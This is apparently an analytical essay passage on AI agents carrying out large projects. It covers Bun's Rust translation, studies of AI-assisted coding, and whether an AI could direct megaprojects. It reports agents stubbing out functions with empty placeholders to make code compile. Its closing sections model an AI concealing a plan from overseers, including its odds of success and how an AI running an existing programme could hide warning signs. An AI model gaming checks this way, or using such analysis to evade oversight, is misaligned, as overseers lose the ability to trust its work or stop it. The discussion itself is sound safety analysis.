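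Bun's old language, Zig, leaves programmers to free memory when the program has finished with it. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and doing it twice can crash the program. The new language, Rust, can free memory automatically, and its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects many of the remaining mistakes. Sumner wanted a literal translation that kept Bun's structure and behaviour. The work had five stages:

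1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of data.
2. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents translated the rest. One wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning.
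4. Agents worked through about 16,000 errors reported by the compiler.
5. Agents repaired the program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Two minutes into the main translation, agents began undoing each other's changes. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with both problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

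The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents for each line of the original code. That excludes Sumner's time and everything after the new code replaced the old on 14 May. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody has tested that estimate. He also says the team would never have done the job by hand, because it could not go a year without new features or security fixes.

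Sumner decided to attempt the translation, chose the language, insisted on a literal copy and judged when the result was good enough. The Bun translation is therefore evidence about how agents carry out a large plan, and only partly about how they make one. It also involved no physical work.

### An existing program and 60,000 tests

The goal of the translation was unusually clear, since the new program had to do what the old one did. Bun's agents could settle most questions by reading the old code, whereas the NHS programme's suppliers had to find out what hospitals needed while building.

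They could also check their work automatically. Bun's tests include more than 60,000 cases with almost 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows the code well, very thorough tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. He also says that rewrites by hand usually go wrong because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy, so work that a team expects to take nine months takes 18 or more. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for the old program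 to change.

People disagree about how much the existing program matters. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer whom Gergely quotes, thinks the model is best at hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks people undersell the result when they say the agents had something to compare against. He thinks AI can build highly complex software wherever people can supply good direction and a way to verify the work. Both views, though, depend on a reliable check. The team had one because it had been writing tests for the existing program for years.

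### Faults that the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the old version did not have, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the old code performed a necessary action inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so that version skipped the action. In another case, a temporary number left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

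In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, criticises the reliance on tests. He asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be enough for a million lines that no human had reviewed. Sumner says he read much of the new code himself, but one person could not have read it all closely in 11 days. Kelley's question is a good one, and the 19 regressions show that the tests did miss things. But Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which rules out some of the faults that the old tests had missed, at least outside the sections marked "unsafe". In those sections, about 4 per cent of the new code, programmers must ensure memory safety themselves.

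Techzine also reports a complaint that someone had altered tests so the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them. Some changes would have been legitimate. For example, one test failed because it expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the new version could read the file.

Outside evidence is mostly favourable. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on Bun, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. Memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions in the old version, but stayed below about 120 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions in the new one. Database connections that used to freeze after a pause also recovered. Prisma limits its claim to the failures it had tested and says people still need to audit the unsafe code. Anthropic's coding tool has used the Rust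 version since June, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer.

Some of the improvement would have been possible without Rust. Kelley argues that engineering time is what removes bugs, and that the work that made Bun smaller had nothing to do with the new language. After the translation, the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers continuously with random input. Nobody knows how well the Zig version would have done with the same work.

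The first stable release (Bun, 2026) came on 20 August, 98 days after the new code replaced the old. If the agents had finished the translation instantly, the whole job would have been only about a tenth shorter. The 98 days include work on new features, so they overstate the time spent on checking. Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September and fixed 202 issues, but Bun had to issue another version the next day, partly to repair a fault that 1.4.1 had introduced. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixes on 10 October. These totals don't show how many of the faults came from the translation.

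### Faster coding and slower review

Two larger studies also found that AI sped up coding more than the steps that follow it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the developers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted.

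The company got close to the target in April 2026, the tenth month. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started, then kept growing with use. With strict controls for the calendar month, the gain at observed levels of use was about 50 per cent, and output took roughly nine months of use to double. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Code changes also became larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

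People struggled to check the extra work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. More of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse or repair did not rise. This is evidence that quality held up, although such figures only include faults that somebody has noticed.

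The plan met its goal, at least by the measure its author had chosen. That measure, the number of pull requests, does not show whether customers received twice as much. The company was also a favourable place to try the plan because it put no limit on AI use. Even there, the gains barely appeared in older code. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

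*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a minority of contributors may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

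The gap between coding and finished products is clearest in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by a cumulative 180 per cent. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the number of projects rose by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent.

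Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links, meaning that human work elsewhere in the chain holds back the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they cannot replace each other at all. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for illustration, the standard formula is:

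output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work AI does, H is the work people do, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26 per cent. Further gains would have to come from more human effort, or from AI taking over tasks that people still do.

The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total use. This is weaker evidence of wasted effort than it seems, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may mostly take users from another.

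### How errors add up over a long plan

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. It defines a system's time horizon as the length of task the system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best systems had reached that limit by the spring of 2026.

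A success rate of 50 per cent is far too low for a long chain of tasks, because ten such tasks in a row would all succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts. Even if each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has only a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming that errors are independent and a single one ruins the plan.

Checking changes the result more than the length of the plan might suggest. The table shows the chance of success when someone catches and repairs a given share of the errors before they do harm:

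| Share of errors caught and repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The translation of Bun involved about 6,500 recorded changes. If each change had a 99 per cent chance of being correct and errors could not be repaired, the project would almost certainly have failed. It succeeded because agents worked in small pieces, and reviewers, the compiler and the tests caught most of the errors. The errors they missed did not ruin the project because the team could repair them later.

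A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors. If they miss errors independently, 4 per cent get past both, and a plan of 100 steps succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If both miss the same errors, 20 per cent get through and the success rate falls to 82 per cent. As with the parallel routes to the atomic bomb, a shared weakness removes much of the benefit. Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that had written the code, so they may well have missed some of the same errors it did. The regressions in code that looked identical in both languages fit that explanation, but human reviewers might have missed them too.

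A planner also needs to know how reliable each step is. Someone who believes that each of 100 steps will succeed 99 per cent of the time will forecast a 37 per cent chance that the whole plan succeeds. If the true figure for each step is 98 per cent, the plan's chance is only 13 per cent.

### Forecasts for work done by agents

Neither the translation of Bun nor the studies of developers tested whether an AI system can forecast the cost or duration of a project. Sumner made Bun's forecasts himself, and he was wrong in both directions. He did not expect the translation to work at first, and on 5 May, according to Techzine, he suggested the new code might never become part of Bun, but it did nine days later.

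Sumner's release dates were too optimistic. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* compiles them from public posts. On 24 June Sumner announced that the new version would ship on 7 July. It took 57 days instead of 13, an overrun of about 340 per cent. On 7 August, 13 days before the release, he wrote that only one more change remained. Willison notes that Sumner's article about the translation took him far longer to publish than the translation itself.

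Piirainen, a disappointed user, also reports that Bun had more than 5,000 pull requests waiting for a decision, and that an automated account had made 15,800 changes in a month, while Sumner had made 790. A backlog of that size makes it hard to predict when a release will be finished, because the team has to decide which changes belong in it and whether they work together.

Sumner's experience suggests that people who plan with agents may overestimate the time for writing code and underestimate the time for everything after it, though one project cannot establish a pattern. Reference class forecasting could correct such errors, but the reference class would be hard to choose. Bun's 11 days would be a poor guide for a program without thorough tests, and a forecast for Bun based on past rewrites by hand would have been a year or more.

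## Which conditions would help or hinder an AI directing a large undertaking

The agents that translated Bun could compare every change with a finished program, and they needed no land, permits or construction workers. Few megaprojects have these advantages. An AI directing one would face many of the obstacles that HS2 and Sentinel faced, and greater intelligence would help with some of them much more than with others.

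In AI-directed action, an AI system makes the plan and the main decisions, with or without human approval. It might plan a project that people have approved, run a whole company or state programme, or act against the people who are supposed to oversee it.

### The returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks how much an AI could achieve if it were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. Just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, a project that is short of something else gains little from more intelligence. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

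Suppose a project takes ten years: four for design and decisions, two for permits and four for construction. An AI that does the design work 100 times faster cuts the total to just over six years. A further tenfold speedup saves only about two more weeks. To save more, the AI would have to shorten the other stages, for example by finding a design that crews can build in two years. Amodei expects such obstacles to hold AI back heavily at first, but he thinks it will find ways around many of them over time.

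The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, thinks the limits are harder to overcome. He argues that people already have more collective brainpower than ever, and that growth depends on building physical objects. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the blog Noahpinion, conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound and that improvements near it are marginal.

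In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answers a related argument from computer science, that hard problems become harder so quickly as they grow that even a much better machine could solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern points out that small advantages can be decisive in competition. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent gains a lot by removing the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes. This is a good reply where there are rivals, but a railway has no opponent, so a slightly better plan produces only a slightly better railway.

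The table rates nine conditions by what more intelligence would do about each obstacle. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Effect of more intelligence | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Removes much of the error in familiar work | Data on unfamiliar work |
| Memory across projects | Removes the obstacle | Access to private records |
| Agreement between planner and executors | Removes much of the obstacle among AI copies, less among people | Contractors who share the owner's interests |
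| Parallel attempts | Removes the obstacle in digital work | Factories and materials for physical attempts |
| Physical tests | Shortens them | Time for slow processes |
| Knowledge held on site | Reduces the gap | People willing to share what they know |
| Labour and materials | Leaves the obstacle at first, may reduce it later | Robots that can do the work |
| Money, land and legal authority | Leaves the obstacle | Someone with the right to grant them |
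| Consent | Settles some disputes | Agreement from people who would lose |

### Better estimates and more options

An AI could read the records of thousands of finished projects, choose a reference class and update its forecast every day. Kahneman's curriculum expert knew how long similar textbooks had taken but ignored this in his own estimate, and software could be built to avoid that mistake. An AI could also carry drawings, prices and records of past mistakes from one project to the next, even when the engineers leave.

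An AI could use only what somebody had recorded. Flyvbjerg's and Merrow's databases are private, and the Department of Health never set a full baseline for the benefits of its computer programme. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Sentinel's planners also had too little data. An AI with the same files might have recommended inspecting the silos, but it could not have told from the files which ones were tilting.

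Better estimates would also reduce the selection effect, in which choosing the lowest of ten honest estimates led to an overrun of 45 per cent. If an AI halves the errors, to a standard deviation of 10 on a true cost of 100, the lowest of the ten averages about 85 and the overrun falls to 18 per cent. But an AI can draw up a thousand designs with little effort, and choosing the lowest estimate from that many can cancel the whole gain. The lowest of a thousand estimates averages 3.24 standard deviations below the true cost, or about 68, and the overrun rises to 48 per cent.

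A planner can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + V / (V + E) × (estimate − average)

If the true costs and the errors in the estimates have equal variance, and the average design costs 100, a design estimated at 70 should have a budget of 85, halfway between the estimate and the average. The calculation is easy, but the planner has to know how large its own errors are, and it can learn this reliably only from finished projects.

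Accurate forecasts don't remove the motive to understate costs. A promoter who dislikes the AI's figure can change the assumptions and rerun the forecast until the project looks affordable.

### Agreement and knowledge on site

Large projects often suffer because the people carrying out the plan have their own interests. Glushko refused to build engines for the N1, and Fujitsu and the Department of Health fought over who should pay for changes. Copies of one AI model would have no rival factories or careers to protect, so they might cooperate more easily. They would still need clear instructions, as Bun's agents did, and might share blind spots. Human contractors would bargain with an AI much as they do with a ministry.

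A planner also needs to know what is happening on site. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with Joseph Walker, Fukuyama cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that nearly all useful economic information is local, and applies it to organisations. German military doctrine gave junior officers wide freedom because they could see the fighting and the general could not, and Toyota let any assembly-line worker stop the line. He thinks a leader should delegate more when subordinates are more capable. For example, the Federal Reserve can trust its economists with complex judgements, while airport security staff need simple rules.

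The need to make decisions locally is usually an argument against central planning, but it may favour an AI with many copies. A ministry has only a few people as able as its best engineer, whereas an AI could assign an equally capable copy to every site and let it make the local decisions. Cameras and sensors would also help it measure progress. HS2 Ltd lost track of how much railway it had built, and careful measurement could have prevented this.

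Sensors can't record everything that people know, and people may have reasons to keep quiet. A contractor who expects to receive the unspent reserve will not volunteer that the job will be cheap. Amodei himself is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of running an economy from the centre without market prices, though a megaproject is a much smaller task.

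### Digital attempts and physical tests

In digital work, another attempt costs little more than the computing it uses. Repeating the Bun translation would cost about $165,000, while the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge cost $500 million. An AI could so try many more approaches to a software problem than Groves could afford for the bomb, though the extra attempts would help less if they all had the same weakness.

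Physical work is harder to speed up, though Fukuyama seems to overstate the difficulty. He argues that inventors always have to build something, watch it fail and change it, and that no amount of superintelligence could replace this by simulating how objects behave. But engineers rarely need a perfect simulation. Gwern gives the example of finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, which is extremely hard to do exactly. By 2007 programmers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can tell where it is.

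Some delays come from a missing idea rather than a missing experiment. Amodei notes that scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system in bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. The Manhattan Project's managers rejected thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, in 1942 but needed it in 1944. An AI comparing combinations of methods might have seen sooner that a weak enrichment process could feed a stronger one, but someone would still have had to build and test the diffusion columns.

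In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on his work with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan sees a large gap between AI models and useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road trials only as fast as safety allowed.

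*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasters at AI Futures Project, quotes this comparison and points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The forecasters conclude that today's AI learns less from each hour of experience than people do, and they see no reason why this should continue. They are probably right that the pace isn't fixed, but showing that a car is safe is a different task from learning to drive. To be 95 per cent confident from trials alone that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an examiner needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure, however intelligent the examiner is. Thirty identical machines could shorten the wait by doing 100 uses each, and a good theory of the machine could justify fewer trials. Still, a theory may omit an effect that nobody has seen, as happened with the xenon at Hanford.

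### Labour, machines and materials

An AI without a body depends on people and machines for every physical step. Fukuyama thinks the success of internet companies has misled people about this, because software is easy to copy while makers of physical goods reach diminishing returns much sooner.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought describe how AI might overcome this limit. Davidson developed the argument with Rose Hadshar in 2025. He and MacAskill expect AI to direct human workers first, then to control robots and factories that can produce more of themselves, and finally to manufacture things atom by atom. The first stage is plausible, since people can follow instructions without understanding the whole plan, as many workers at Oak Ridge did.

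How fast robots could take over is much less certain. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. If robots start with 0.1 per cent of an economy's output, they need ten doublings to match the rest of it, which would take ten years at Binder's rate and ten weeks at the weekly rate.

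Fukuyama would reply that the planet sets limits. He thinks that even 10 per cent annual growth in China, America and Europe would soon exhaust land, water and energy. At that rate, output grows to 2.6 times its starting level in a decade, but if it doubled every year it would grow to about 1,000 times. Better technology can raise these limits by producing more from the same materials, but a thousandfold increase would test them severely.

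A more immediate problem is that the first robot factories would themselves be large construction projects. They would need sites, power connections, permits and human builders, and could be late for the same reasons as other projects. Binder's figure is for an economy that is already fully automated, so it doesn't measure how long it would take to reach that point.

### Money, land and consent

Fukuyama's best example is supplying clean water to a city that lacks it, which an engineer at a leading AI company had suggested AI would soon be able to do. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, waterworks staff fear for their jobs, businesses object to having their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices. He says an AI might understand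 these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

He also says that such a city lacks "an implementation plan", and making plans is intellectual work. An AI might schedule the street works in an order that spares most businesses, or calculate the cost of guaranteeing the staff their jobs. Such a plan could win over some opponents if somebody pays for it, but it would not disarm a gang.

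In the interview with Walker, Fukuyama adds that political judgement depends heavily on context, because what works in one Indian state may fail in another. He doubts that a computer could weigh this kind of experience properly. This is a weaker objection, since people also learn about unfamiliar places by reading and asking questions. He is more convincing when he says that nobody wants to give up power, which a better plan doesn't change.

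Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in the essay behind the talk. They think power matters rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They also expect institutions to adopt AI slowly for decisions with serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis in hospitals missed two thirds of cases.

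The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It also expects a superintelligent AI to help overcome obstacles such as red tape by influencing bureaucracies.

Each side's evidence applies to a different kind of decision. Amodei observes that individuals usually adopt new technology when the choice is their own, while badly held back technologies, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Most megaprojects also depend on collective decisions, since engineers cannot, for example, grant a railway the right to cross a farm. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence therefore seems more relevant to them. AI may still influence these decisions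 indirectly, through officials who use it to write their advice.

### Whether human failures predict AI failures

Few large projects deliver everything that was promised, but a project can go far over budget and still work, as the atomic bomb did. The record therefore gives more reason to doubt an AI's budgets and completion dates than to doubt that its projects would eventually work.

Human-run projects may also be the wrong reference class. An AI could copy itself, work without rest and instantly share what it learns, which no construction company can do. But it might lack a body, legal standing and the trust of the people it needs. The success rate of human projects is therefore an unreliable estimate for AI, and could be too high or too low.

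Gwern argues that small advantages accumulate. By one rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 should have scored about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. But a plan with five steps that must all succeed, each with a 94 per cent chance, works only 73 per cent of the time, and every added step lowers the odds further. A project with reserves is more like the match, because its managers can recover from a failed step.

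Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take an argument of this kind much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to have aims its makers did not choose, and to defeat any human attempt to stop it. They think people can predict this without knowing how it would win, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves. The analogy supports the idea that people may fail to foresee an AI's strategy, but it is weaker evidence that the AI must win. Chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, whereas people would start with nearly all the land, money and machinery, and an AI might not know their plans.

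### An AI planning an approved project

An AI planning an approved project is the easiest case, because people have already supplied the money and the authority. How much it helped would depend on when they asked for its advice. An AI consulted on HS2 before 2020 might have warned that the design wasn't developed enough for a reliable budget, and one consulted on Sentinel might have asked for a survey of the silos. Ministers and generals would still have had to accept a delay to follow that advice, and HS2 officials felt pressure to keep the project moving.

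Overruns could shrink simply because budgets became more realistic, as may have happened with England's roads. Even then, a government could use the better estimates to reject projects that aren't worth their true cost.

Checking an AI's forecasts would take years, because most megaprojects approved in 2026 will not open until the 2030s. Researchers could test an AI on finished projects instead, but its training data may include the outcomes. The best check would be for governments to publish AI forecasts before approving projects and later compare them with the results.

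### An AI running a company or a state programme

An AI would have far more scope if it ran a whole organisation. The Manhattan Project and Apollo both had someone who could settle disputes and a sponsor that kept to its goal. An AI in charge could settle disputes within minutes if people obeyed it, but it could not stop a sponsor from changing its mind. The American nuclear aircraft programme had eight successive objectives in nine years, and even a brilliant manager would not have prevented those changes.

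A company run by an AI could hire workers, buy land and sign contracts through its human directors, but it would need permits like any other company and could not compel people as a state can. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth. Such governments might, since they can ignore objections and clear land as quickly as the Manhattan Project did in wartime. But an authoritarian state can still be unable to settle a quarrel between its own designers, as happened with the N1.

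Amodei is hopeful that AI advisers might help countries match the growth of several East Asian economies, which grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. He notes that their planners achieved this by using a few levers, such as promoting exports, rather than by controlling everything. He does not think governments should hand their economic policy over to an AI. The East Asian example is encouraging, but he chose countries that succeeded, and other countries that tried to plan their industries failed.

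Giving an AI a secure budget and wide discretion would remove many of the obstacles that delay projects, but some of those obstacles are useful, such as the public scrutiny that the Manhattan Project escaped. Some projects should be cancelled early, as the nuclear aircraft should have been, and an AI that was very good at keeping a programme going could make this harder. Someone outside the programme would need the information and the power to stop it.

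### An AI acting against its overseers

An AI acting without permission would lack much of what made the bomb and Apollo possible. Groves could borrow silver from the Treasury, and Webb could turn to the president after the Apollo fire. Both programmes tested their machines and survived serious failures that everyone in charge knew about. An AI hiding its plan could not openly ask for money, people or more time, and the first failure anyone noticed might end the plan.

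Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of a visible failure. If the plan is approved, the AI can repair each failure and finish late, but if it is hidden and overseers stop it at the first failure, it has only a 36 per cent chance of being completed. That chance rises to 60 per cent if overseers notice only half of the failures and the AI repairs the rest. If the AI could make five independent attempts, each with a 36 per cent chance, it would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Overseers would probably tighten their controls after catching the first attempt, so later ones should be harder.

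An AI's chances also depend on its aim. Every essential part of a metro has to work before it can open, but a single fault can close it, as unstable ground did on Madrid's Line 7B. An AI that only wanted to cause damage might need far less cooperation than a builder, and the record of construction projects is a poor guide to how likely it is to succeed. But people repair what breaks, so taking control of a society and keeping it, or doing permanent harm to all of humanity, would be a large undertaking that nobody has carried out before. The atomic bomb and Apollo suggest that work of that kind needs slack and repeated tests, which are hard to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence might find a route with fewer steps than any human can imagine, and the record of past projects is not enough to rule that out.

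The political obstacles that Fukuyama describes offer less protection here. Amodei includes laws and human consent among the limits on AI, but he assumes the AI wants to respect them. An AI that did not want to would be held back only where people could detect and stop what it was doing.

An AI might also not need to start from nothing. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the most important adopters of AI. A system that already ran a large programme for one of them would have a budget, staff and the authority to give orders, which would provide much of the slack that a hidden plan normally lacks. Its overseers would also find warning signs harder to interpret, because large projects often run late and over budget for innocent reasons.
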